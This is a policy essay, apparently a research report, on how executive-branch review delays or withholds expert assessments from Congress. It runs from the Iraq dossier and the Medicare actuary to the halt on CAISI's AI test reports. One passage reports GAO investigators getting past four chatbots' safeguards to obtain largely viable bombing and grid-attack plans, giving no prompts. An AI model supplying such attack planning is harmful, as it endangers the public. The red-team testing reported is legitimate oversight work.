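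In January 2003, staff working under Alastair Campbell, British Prime Minister Tony Blair's communications director, compiled a paper on how Iraq hid its weapons from UN inspectors. They combined some intelligence with long passages copied from published articles, chiefly one by the researcher Ibrahim al-Marashi, whom they did not credit. They also strengthened some of his wording, such as changing "opposition groups" that Iraq aided in hostile countries to "terrorist organisations".

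The Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees assessments for the British government, did not clear the paper. The committee might not have objected to the main message, since it had judged in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

The government gave the paper to journalists and then to Parliament. On 3 February Blair told the House of Commons that the government had issued further intelligence. The paper's introduction mentioned intelligence among its sources, but readers could not tell which parts came from intelligence and which from an academic journal. Glen Rangwala, a Cambridge lecturer, recognised the copied text within days.

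Two committees of parliamentarians investigated. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in July 2003 that the paper had been almost wholly counter-productive. It found that Blair, who had not known where the text came from, had inadvertently misrepresented the paper's status. In September the Intelligence and Security Committee criticized the government for publishing intelligence without checking it with the agency that supplied it or clearing it with the Joint Intelligence Committee.

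Some of the copied material described Iraq's security services accurately, although parts were years out of date. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons to hide, but the reviewed estimates in both countries had also been wrong about the stockpiles.

### North Korea's missiles, read aloud in 2013

The DIA completed a classified assessment of North Korea's nuclear programme in March 2013. The agency judged, with moderate confidence, that North Korea had nuclear weapons that ballistic missiles could deliver, though with low reliability. Representative Doug Lamborn read this judgement aloud at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 11 April, from a passage marked unclassified. General Martin Dempsey, the most senior US military officer, declined to discuss it.

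Lamborn told his colleagues that the judgement was the DIA's, and he included its confidence level and the doubt about reliability. He didn't tell them whether other agencies agreed. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said in a statement the same day that the passage was not an assessment by the whole intelligence community, and that North Korea had not yet demonstrated everything it needed for a nuclear-armed missile.

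Clapper did not claim that the DIA was wrong. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in 2017, and the Washington Post reported that summer that the DIA believed North Korea had made a warhead small enough for a missile. That is consistent with the DIA's earlier judgement but does not prove that North Korea could already do this in 2013. The public evidence does not establish who was right at the time.

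### The first assessment of the strikes on Iran

On 22 June 2025, American aircraft and missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump said they had been obliterated. Within about two days, the DIA produced a preliminary assessment which, according to press reports on 24 June, found that the strikes had probably set Iran's programme back by only a few months.

The assessment was uncoordinated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters on 26 June that the document itself stated this, along with its low confidence and gaps in the information, so anyone who read the original would have found a clear warning. Congress appears to have received the assessment through a classified network that lets legislators and staff read intelligence documents. Axios reported that officials had posted it there shortly before the leak, but that does not establish who leaked it.

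CIA director John Ratcliffe publicly contradicted the DIA's finding on 25 June. He cited new intelligence that the strikes had destroyed several key facilities, which Iran would need years to rebuild. A Pentagon spokesman said in early July that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years. The administration also moved to limit the intelligence it shared with Congress.

These estimates may partly measure different things. Rebuilding a destroyed plant could take years, but a country that had saved its enriched uranium and some centrifuges might produce material for one bomb much sooner. In the months after the strikes, inspectors could not check what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium, so the DIA's first estimate remains disputed.

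### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Review by others | What legislators were told about disagreement | Was the office right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, missile gap | Yes, and the Air Force dissented | The estimates contained the dissents, but public testimony could omit them | No, and the agreed estimate was also far too high |
| Feith's office, 2003 annex | The CIA reviewed it after the Senate committee had it | No known notice, and the addendum left out key corrections | Wrong on Prague, unsupported on cooperation |
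| British dossier | No clearance by the Joint Intelligence Committee | Nothing, and Blair called it intelligence | Partly accurate, but Iraq had no stockpiles to hide |
| DIA, North Korea | Not an agreed assessment | Clapper's statement, the same day | Unresolved for 2013 |
| DIA, Iran | None before it reached Congress | The document stated that it was uncoordinated | Disputed |

A missing label and a missing review cause different kinds of harm. The 2013 confusion was a labelling problem, which Clapper fixed with a short statement, without asking the DIA to change its text. A label would also have prevented much of the damage from the British dossier, because MPs would probably not have treated a communications unit's compilation of articles as new intelligence. However, it would not have restored the words that the unit had changed.

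Feith's annex needed a proper review. A notice that the CIA had not approved it would have warned senators, but they still could not have discovered that nobody had met the "well placed source". The CIA's reviewers identified this problem within weeks, but their work was of limited use to the committees because Feith's office decided which corrections to pass on. The CIA could have avoided this by sending its corrections directly to the committees.

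Neither remedy would have corrected the missile estimates. The agencies had reviewed them and recorded the dissents, but they lacked the evidence to tell which dissent was right.

Gimble's minimum standard, that an office should identify any disagreement it has not resolved, is still sensible. Edelman's objection has some merit, since staff have to know what other agencies think before they can describe a disagreement. But they can always say in one sentence, without anyone's permission, who wrote a document and who has not reviewed it.

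Such a sentence describes only how an office produced its estimate. In 2025, officials cited the DIA's own caveats as reasons to dismiss its finding, although an uncoordinated estimate can be correct. But if all such estimates had been kept from Congress until the agencies agreed, legislators would have had little to weigh against the President's claim that the sites were obliterated in the first days after the strikes.

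## When has review delayed, altered or withheld an estimate?

Reviewers can also keep a sound estimate from legislators, soften its wording, or delay it until it is of little use. The officials responsible usually give a reason, such as the President's right to control what his departments tell Congress or the need for better science. These reasons are sometimes good, which makes this kind of failure harder to judge than a failure to review an estimate at all.

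### The Medicare actuary's cost estimates

In 2003 Congress debated adding prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Richard Foster, a career civil servant, was Chief Actuary at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme. A 1997 law required him to follow professional standards of actuarial independence and allowed the government to remove him only for cause.

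Foster's analysis showed that the legislation would cost 25 to 50 per cent more than the administration's public estimates, according to California Healthline's *CMS Chief Actuary Says White House Had His Cost Estimates*. He later testified that he had shared the analysis in June 2003 with the President's health policy adviser and a senior OMB official. After Congress passed the bill, OMB put the cost at $534 billion over ten years, which was about a third above the original target of about $400 billion and within Foster's range.

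Legislators had asked Foster for his figures before they voted. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services—Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004) describes how Thomas Scully, the head of CMS, stopped him from answering. In May 2003 Scully rebuked Foster for giving enrolment figures to the majority staff director of the House Ways and Means Committee. On 4 June Scully's assistant told Foster not to answer the committee's requests and warned him that "the consequences of insubordination are extremely severe". Scully also warned a senior minority aide on the committee that he would dismiss Foster immediately if Foster gave Congress certain figures.

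Foster left several requests unanswered. The committee's minority staff had asked for the total cost of the bill, and Senators Mark Dayton and Edward Kennedy had asked what premiums patients would pay.

There is no sign that Scully doubted the numbers. He let Foster do the calculations, and Foster sent similar analyses to OMB. Foster told the Ways and Means Committee that Scully had decided on a "political basis" what to release. In a 2011 speech reported by Managed Healthcare Executive, Foster said Scully had never tried to change the analysis but had been selective about which results reached Congress. A legislator could therefore have received accurate figures from CMS and still have been misled about the bill.

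Two investigations followed, on different questions. In *Statement of Dara Corrigan Acting Principal Deputy Inspector General*, Corrigan, reporting for the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees CMS, confirmed that CMS had withheld the estimates and that Scully had threatened Foster, but found no evidence of a crime. She also concluded that the actuary had no legal authority to send information to Congress on his own, because the head of CMS had the final say. According to the reasoning quoted in California Healthline's *CMS Did Not Violate Law by Barring Medicare Cost Estimates*, Foster's position freed him from supervision in his actuarial work but not in what he disclosed. Corrigan took no position on whether withholding the estimates was good policy.

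GAO considered whether the government could lawfully pay Scully. For every year since 1998, Congress had prohibited using federal money to pay any official who prevents, or threatens to prevent, an employee from communicating with Congress about the agency's work. Scully had told journalists that he blocked at least one estimate, according to the U.S. Senate (2004) letter that asked for GAO's opinion. GAO decided in September 2004 that the prohibition applied and recommended that HHS recover his salary from the time he first silenced Foster.

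Lawyers at HHS and the Justice Department argued that applying the law to Scully would be unconstitutional because it could force officials to release privileged information and would limit the President's control over his subordinates. GAO replied that nobody had asked Foster for classified material. It added that the administration had published its Medicare plan in March 2003, so cost estimates made afterwards were not part of its deliberations over that plan. GAO accepted that an agency may choose who states its official position and may require employees to report their contacts with Congress, but said that legislators had asked Foster for estimates and technical help, which are not statements of policy.

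GAO's distinction is persuasive, but the law did little for legislators in this case. GAO issued its opinion nine months after the President signed the bill, and Scully had already left the government by then. The law also doesn't require employees to answer Congress, so a cautious employee may stay silent even without a supervisor's threat.

Congress and the executive branch have argued for more than a century over whether civil servants may speak to Congress directly. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and Taft ordered them to go through their department heads, and in 1912 Congress passed a law protecting their right to give it information. The salary rule began in 1971 as a response to a Postmaster General who wanted the Postal Service to speak to Congress "with only one voice". Vought used almost the same phrase in his 2025 memorandum on clearance.

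### Two scientists' testimony on climate change

When OMB reviewed the testimony that James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, had prepared for a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 1989, it added language that made his conclusions about global warming seem less certain. Hansen told the senators at the hearing that the added language did not reflect his view, and the White House acknowledged that OMB had made the change. The senators learned of it because Hansen was there in person and was willing to contradict his written statement.

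In June 2019 Rod Schoonover, an analyst at INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, prepared a written statement for the House Intelligence Committee on climate change and national security. According to press reports at the time, White House officials objected that the statement's scientific section did not fit the administration's position on climate change. INR would not remove the section, and the White House would not clear the statement. Schoonover spoke at the hearing, but his written testimony was not entered into the record.

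The White House judged Schoonover's analysis of the evidence by whether it fitted the administration's position, much as OMB judges agencies' views on legislation. The committee could still question him, but it did not have the full text to check his answers against.

### Chemical assessments held up in review

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) is a database of the agency's scientific positions on how more than 540 chemicals may affect human health. EPA and the states use IRIS assessments, which are not themselves regulations, to decide, for example, how much of a chemical drinking water may contain. A new assessment can therefore be expensive for other parts of the government. Many military bases are contaminated with naphthalene, a component of jet fuel, and the Department of Defense might have to clean them up if EPA found the chemical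 more dangerous than it had thought.

In 2004 OMB began to review EPA's draft assessments and collect other agencies' comments on them. It later required two reviews of every assessment, one before independent scientists examined the draft and one after EPA had responded to those scientists. EPA could not proceed until OMB confirmed orally that EPA had dealt with the comments. OMB said the reviews would improve the assessments by adding input from scientists across the government.

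GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2008), a study for the Senate's environment committee, found that EPA was sending OMB many more drafts but finishing few assessments:

| Fiscal year | IRIS staff (full-time equivalent) | Drafts sent to OMB for first review | Assessments finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 12.8 | None (review had not begun) | 11 |
| 2004 | 27 | 1 | 4 |
| 2005 | 37 | 5 | 4 |
| 2006 | 37 | 16 | 2 |
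| 2007 | 37 | 16 | 2 |

By December 2007, 16 draft assessments had completed the first review, which took seven and a half months on average. Five had completed the second, which took between ten days and almost four months. OMB had no deadline for either review, although it must generally review a proposed regulation within 90 days. EPA changed its annual performance goal from the number of assessments it finished to the number it sent to OMB, because it no longer controlled when they would be finished.

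GAO objected most strongly to the secrecy. Agencies that might have to pay for a clean-up could comment on the science, but OMB treated their comments and EPA's replies as internal documents. The first public draft already included changes these agencies had requested, and readers could not tell which changes those were or why EPA had made them. OMB had also directed EPA to abandon five assessments after a year in review. They were the programme's first assessments of short-term exposure, and EPA had started them partly to help it carry out the Clean Air Act. EPA officials said OMB never explained the decision.

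Requests for better evidence delayed EPA's naphthalene assessment for years. EPA began the assessment in 2002 and had a draft by 2004. OMB and the Department of Defense thought the draft too uncertain and suggested waiting for more research. EPA sent it to independent reviewers anyway, but OMB continued to object and told EPA to convene a second panel on some tests that OMB thought scientists could do quickly. That panel met in April 2005 and concluded that the tests could not be done quickly. EPA decided to go ahead in September 2006, but by then its older assessment of the chemical's noncancer effects was also out of date, so it added those effects to the work and was drafting again in early 2008.

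OMB disputed GAO's account, writing that only EPA could finalise an assessment, that reviewers had generally commented promptly, and that GAO had ignored whether the reviews improved the assessments. The last criticism is fair, since GAO did not evaluate the assessments' scientific quality and some EPA officials said that reviewers had given them valuable comments. OMB also argued that officials would be less candid if the public could read their comments. But officials at the Departments of Defense and Energy and at NASA told GAO that they did not mind publication, because their comments would be scientific.

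The interagency review was only one cause of the delays. Of the 70 assessments in progress in December 2007, 48 had been under way for more than five years, so EPA had begun them before OMB's reviews existed. EPA left its chloroform assessment without staff for at least two years and delayed others to wait for new studies. Legislators caused delays too. In November 2004 the chairman of the Senate environment committee asked EPA to hold its formaldehyde assessment for an updated study that he expected to take at most 18 months. Three years later the study was still unfinished.

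A seven-month review can delay an assessment by much more than seven months, because new studies and methods appear during the wait. Staff then have to update the draft and may have to send it through the same reviews again. GAO thought this became a serious problem once an assessment took longer than two years. Regulators also have to make decisions in the meantime. For a 2004 rule on wood-products factories, EPA set aside its own outdated figure for formaldehyde and used an industry-funded institute's estimate that made the chemical seem about 2,400 times less potent.

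GAO recommended that EPA set deadlines for everyone who comments on a draft, publish the comments, and give two years' notice of planned assessments so that other agencies could do their research beforehand. EPA was then considering a rule that would let other agencies suspend an assessment for up to 18 months while they did research on a chemical important to their work. Later in 2008, GAO's *EPA Science* judged that EPA's revised process further limited the credibility and timeliness of its assessments. EPA eventually began publishing the other agencies' comments, and GAO praised it for this in a later report, according to *GAO Releases New Report on IRIS*, a post by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform. Publication seems the most useful of these changes for legislators, because it lets them see a disagreement before the agencies resolve it.

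### Intelligence that stopped reaching Congress

An administration can also withhold an assessment by not scheduling its delivery. The Director of National Intelligence was due to present the annual Worldwide Threat Assessment to the House Intelligence Committee on 12 February 2020, but the administration postponed the hearing without explanation. COVID-19 was spreading at the time, and two officials who had read the draft told Time that it warned the United States was unprepared for a pandemic. No law required the director to present the assessment, but directors had done so by custom since 2006.

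Legislators probably lost less information on this subject through the postponement than it first appears, because the previous year's public assessment had contained a similar warning on page 29. But they did lose the chance to ask about it at a public hearing.

More recent interruptions affected both the writing and delivery of joint assessments. *Little lily pads*, in The Straits Times, carried a Reuters investigation published before the November 2026 midterm elections. It drew on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. Two US officials said the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, during a dispute with ODNI, then led by Tulsi Gabbard. The council had relied heavily on CIA analysts for subjects such as Iran and Russia. The CIA still shared intelligence with the council and worked on some of its reports, but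 concentrated on its own assessments. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

Two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that Gabbard's office had twice briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to legislators and their staff. The first pause came days after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the second after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Gabbard's team had accused legislators of leaking to the press. Each pause came when Congress had most reason to ask what the intelligence agencies knew, though leaks are a legitimate concern. In 2025 her office also stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, has resumed those briefings.

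Both agencies disputed the overall account. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in producing assessments through the President's daily briefing and the NIC. An ODNI official said the number of assessments had stayed close to "historic trendlines". The CIA spokesperson did not directly address whether the agency's analysts still co-author the council's assessments, and an agency could take part by commenting on drafts that others wrote. ODNI's claim is harder to reconcile with the Reuters report, in which two people said the council had slowed production and another US official said Gabbard "did not utilise the NIC". Without published counts of the council's assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether production slowed.

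Two former officials and a current one said some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House, for fear of retaliation. If so, legislators may receive a fully reviewed document that analysts wrote without the unwelcome judgements, and a count of estimates delayed, altered or withheld in review would not reveal the omission.

### When is it better to hear the analyst directly?

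A legislator who hears directly from an analyst avoids the risk that a superior will withhold the finding, but loses any corrections that review would have made. The political scientists Gailmard and Patty (2013) modeled this choice mathematically in *Stovepiping*, named for the practice of sending unfiltered information straight to a decision-maker.

The model has three parties. A decision-maker relies on an agent, such as a government agency, that can censor what it passes on. An outsider may also have access to the agent's information and can give the decision-maker an uncensored but lower-quality version. Each party may want a different policy.

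This example is much simpler than their model, and its numbers are invented. A transport agency discovers that a rail project has $20 million more than it needs. A legislator who knew this would cut $20 million, but the agency would prefer a cut of $8 million. Without that information, she would cut nothing. Both sides measure their loss as the square of the gap between the actual cut and the one they want, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

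Suppose she has to choose one source. The agency's report is exact, but the agency may withhold it, which would leave her with a squared error of 20² = 400. An outside analyst always gives her a figure, but it is $10 million too high or too low, with equal probability, so the squared error is 10² = 100. She should therefore choose the analyst if the agency withholds such findings more than a quarter of the time. If the analyst's error were $15 million, she should choose the analyst only if the agency withheld more than 56 per cent of them. She should therefore accept more withholding when review improves accuracy by a larger amount.

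Now suppose she can hear from both. The agency has to consider what she will do if it hides the finding:

| What happens | The legislator's cut | The agency's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agency hides the finding and no analyst reaches her | $0 | 8² = 64 |
| The agency reports the finding | $20 million | 12² = 144 |
| The agency hides it and she hears the rough figure | $10 million or $30 million | (2² + 22²) ÷ 2 = 244 |

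Without the analyst, the agency does better by hiding the finding. If it expects the legislator to hear the rough figure, it does better by reporting the finding, because it dislikes the risk of a $30 million cut. In this example, the agency reports whenever the chance that the analyst will reach her is above 80/180, or about 44 per cent.

The result depends on the analyst being less accurate than the agency. If the analyst's figure were exact, hiding the finding could at worst lead to the same $20 million cut as reporting it, so the agency might as well hide it and hope that she hears nothing. Gailmard and Patty reach the same general conclusion, that an outsider can cause the agent to pass on more information precisely because the outsider's information is worse.

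They also find an opposite effect. The agent may destroy the information so that neither the agent nor the outsider can give the decision-maker grounds to change policy. In the example, destroying the finding returns the agency's loss to 64, so the agency would destroy it unless the expected penalty were greater than 80. A direct channel can therefore help or harm the decision-maker, depending on what each party wants and how likely the outsider is to have the information.

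The example helps to explain how Scully's threats made it safer to withhold a figure. They frightened Foster, which reduced the chance that legislators would hear the figure from anyone but Scully. The salary rule is meant to raise that chance again. Whatever the motive, an order to stop work, such as OMB's order to abandon the five chemical assessments, has an effect similar to destroying information, because it leaves no finding for anyone to pass on.

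The model has only three parties, so it leaves out much of what happens in real reviews. It has no other agencies to correct the agent's mistakes or insist on a recorded dissent, which is the main benefit of coordination. A second paper, Patty's *A Theory of Cabinet-Making* (2013), studies groups whose members can say anything without penalty. It finds that adding a member can improve the information the group shares, even if the new member is not truthful, because it changes how credible the others are to one another. It also finds that excluding people can sometimes be better.

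My example leaves out time, so it doesn't capture the harm from delaying the naphthalene assessment, which nobody hid. I also assumed that the legislator knows how inaccurate the analyst is. The senators who received Feith's annex on Iraq and al-Qaida did not know how inaccurate his "well placed source" was. A legislator who overrates a direct source may do worse than one who hears nothing.

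## How should government assessments of AI be reviewed before Congress sees them?

As of December 2026, Congress has few government test results on frontier models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, still tests the models but has stopped publishing its findings. No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so Congress could decide almost from scratch who should review its assessments, how long the review may take and who may withhold them.

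### What CAISI tests and used to publish

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It evaluates foreign models as well as American ones that developers volunteer for testing, mainly to see whether they can help people with cyber attacks or biological weapons.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, used to publish some of its results. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart released joint reports on models from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which they had tested before release. In September 2025, it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found DeepSeek's models less capable and easier to misuse. Legislators could read these reports as soon as the public could, without waiting for a witness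 to be cleared to testify.

NIST left some work unpublished even before the present dispute. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays a WIRED account of an October 2024 exercise in which about 40 researchers looked for weaknesses in several AI systems. NIST finished a report but never released it. People familiar with the matter said NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former staff member said publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. If the account is right, NIST withheld the report to avoid an objection that nobody had yet made.

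CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over, according to Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Few people doubt the quality of its staff, but no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to them.

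### The June 2026 order and the halt on reports

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as providing for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and a period in which the government can review a model before release. Developers take part voluntarily. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order contains no licensing or pre-clearance requirement.

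The signed text gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

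The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The White House reportedly met the deadline but did not publish the framework. Developers were already giving feedback on a draft by late July, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October, two Democratic senators asked administration officials how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

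The order is public, but the instruction to CAISI is known only from unnamed people. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, appeared about a week after Trump signed the order. People familiar with the matter said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over the testing of models. Others were upset because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

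A White House spokeswoman replied that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the whole administration was working closely together. In her quoted remarks, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. But the Associated Press independently reported in November that publication had stopped. By then, a pause meant to last only as long as a 60-day drafting exercise had lasted five months.

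The halt began just before a decision that Congress might have wanted to check. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but its results apparently had little influence on the outcome. Legislators had no published assessment they could use to judge whether the department had overreacted.

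### What Congress asked

Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration in early August. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) quotes the letter at length. The senators asked what standards the administration used to call a model a national security risk and what legal authority it used to restrict access. They argued that officials who use powers delegated by Congress, such as export control, must keep Congress fully informed. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

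The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports. The release about the senators' letter does not mention the halted reports, so those questions probably reached the administration some other way. The administration has not publicly answered them.

Concern about CAISI is bipartisan. On 13 October, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to give CAISI the budget and expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also wanted CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

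### The case for a line to the White House, and against it

Two reports in the autumn described closer White House control. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, according to a White House official cited by The Information. CNA carried a Reuters summary of that article as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios about six months earlier to help manage CAISI. This fits the informal reporting line that two former officials described to the Associated Press, but the accounts may concern different arrangements, and nobody has published a document setting out either one.

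The case for the change is reasonable. The White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. The June shutdown supports this, since CAISI had technical knowledge of the model but little part in deciding what to do. Supporters also told the Associated Press that a place near the President could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

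Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the AI industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also objected to treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He argued that this draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different readers. Moving CAISI closer to the President should help him hear its findings, but it does nothing for Congress and could leave it worse off. In 2003 the administration had the Medicare actuary's cost estimates, but Thomas Scully kept them from legislators. The danger is in letting the same officials act on a finding and decide who else may read it.

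### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

Congress can get some evidence without CAISI or the White House. On 18 November 2026, GAO, Congress's auditor, released a report on the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had requested it. Pfluger (2026), a Republican, had also asked GAO in March to examine how terrorists might use AI.

An earlier GAO technology assessment described how developers test their own models. This time, GAO's investigators ran their own tests of the products without telling the companies. They used survey and web-traffic data to pick widely used American platforms, then randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, according to MeriTalk (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) records that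 the tests took place in spring 2026 on the consumer versions available then, such as the GPT-5 series and Claude 4.

All four platforms refused some requests or triggered other safeguards, but the investigators got around these and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They then checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO's Kevin Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander confirmed the explosive device would detonate.

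GAO called the plans "largely viable" but did not claim that a real attack would succeed. One plan proposed a date that did not match its target event, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans.

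The four companies sent written comments, which GAO printed with the report. The most important objection came from Anthropic, which said that GAO had not compared the chatbots with what a person could find without one and so had no measure of "uplift", the extra help a user gets from the model. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. It also agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not show which platform was safer.

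OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. The test was not independent, and it was probably an easy one, because an investigator would reword the request after each refusal.

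Google said GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had since strengthened its safeguards and that it treated the paid American accounts GAO used as less risky than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

Anthropic's objection limits what a legislator can conclude from the tests. They are good evidence that a determined user could get past the safeguards of spring 2026, but weak evidence about how much harder the same planning would have been with a search engine. The tests are therefore more useful to a committee considering a law on safeguards than to one estimating how much danger AI adds.

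GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products rather than a federal agency. It also withheld its prompts and the names attached to each result, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce them, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Even so, readers can see the finding, the objections and GAO's replies together. By contrast, readers of EPA's draft chemical assessments could not see other agencies' comments when OMB kept them secret.

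### Five review rules applied to one case

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model and judges that it can break into well-defended company networks without human help. A security agency studies the same results but thinks CAISI's practice network was too easy and that the model would fail against a real one. The developer plans to release the model in 30 days, and a Senate committee wants to know how dangerous the model is.

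The table compares five rules that Congress could apply to the assessment. The times are rough and based on the assumption that agencies can coordinate an urgent estimate in three weeks, as the intelligence agencies are supposed to, and that a comment period would last ten days.

| Rule | What the committee learns | When | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House clearance | The administration's position, perhaps with no sign of the dispute | When the White House is satisfied, possibly after release | The White House or the Commerce Secretary |
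| Coordination with recorded dissent | A joint judgement and the view of whichever side lost | About day 21 | The office that runs the review, and any agency that stalls |
| Direct delivery after a comment period | CAISI's judgement with the security agency's objection attached | Day 11 | CAISI's director, or someone who can dismiss the director |
| Competing assessments | Two complete arguments from the same evidence | In the last week before release, at best | Whoever appoints the teams or controls their access |
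| Testing by GAO | What the released model does in GAO's hands | Months after release | GAO itself, but no one in the executive branch |

White House clearance helps here because the White House may know of intelligence that neither office has seen, and it can prevent a careless disclosure of the model's methods. But after three weeks of argument, the committee might receive only one sentence, saying that the administration is working with the developer to understand the model's capabilities. That sentence would be true but would leave out everything the committee wanted to know. An official who disliked CAISI's finding would not have to refuse clearance, because delaying it for a month would be just as effective.

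With coordination, the committee would learn why the agencies disagree. They dispute whether the practice network resembled a real one, and coordination might resolve this because they could agree to rerun the test with stronger defences. If they could not agree, the committee could at least use the dissent to decide what to ask the developer. It would have to insist on seeing the objection next to the main finding, since some of the most useful doubts in the 2002 Iraq estimate were in an annex. The agencies might also settle on a phrase they can both accept but that is too vague for legislators to use, such as "may present elevated cyber risk".

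Direct delivery is the fastest rule that still includes a review. CAISI would send its draft to the security agency on the first day and deliver the assessment on the eleventh with whatever comments had arrived, so a late reviewer could not delay it. US law already has a similar procedure for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. When an inspector general reports an especially serious problem to the head of the agency, the head has seven days to send the report to Congress and may add comments.

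Officials can leave a direct-delivery rule in place but cut the staff and budget of the office that writes the reports. The Pentagon's independent testing office reports to Congress on whether new weapons work. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced its staff by about 74 per cent and its budget by nearly 80 per cent, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). In 2026 the office took its reports off its public website, although the law requires it to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to work out the military's weaknesses from the collected reports. That concern may be genuine, and a published account of what an AI model can do to a network could raise a similar one. It justifies sending some details to a committee in a classified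 annex, as the five senators proposed in August, but not withholding the whole assessment from Congress.

Unlike the Pentagon's testers, CAISI needs the developer's consent to test a model. A company that expects every alarming result to reach a Senate committee within eleven days might stop offering its models for testing. The formal model of direct reporting predicts that an agency may likewise avoid creating information it cannot control. As long as testing is voluntary, a strict reporting rule could therefore leave Congress with less information than a lenient one.

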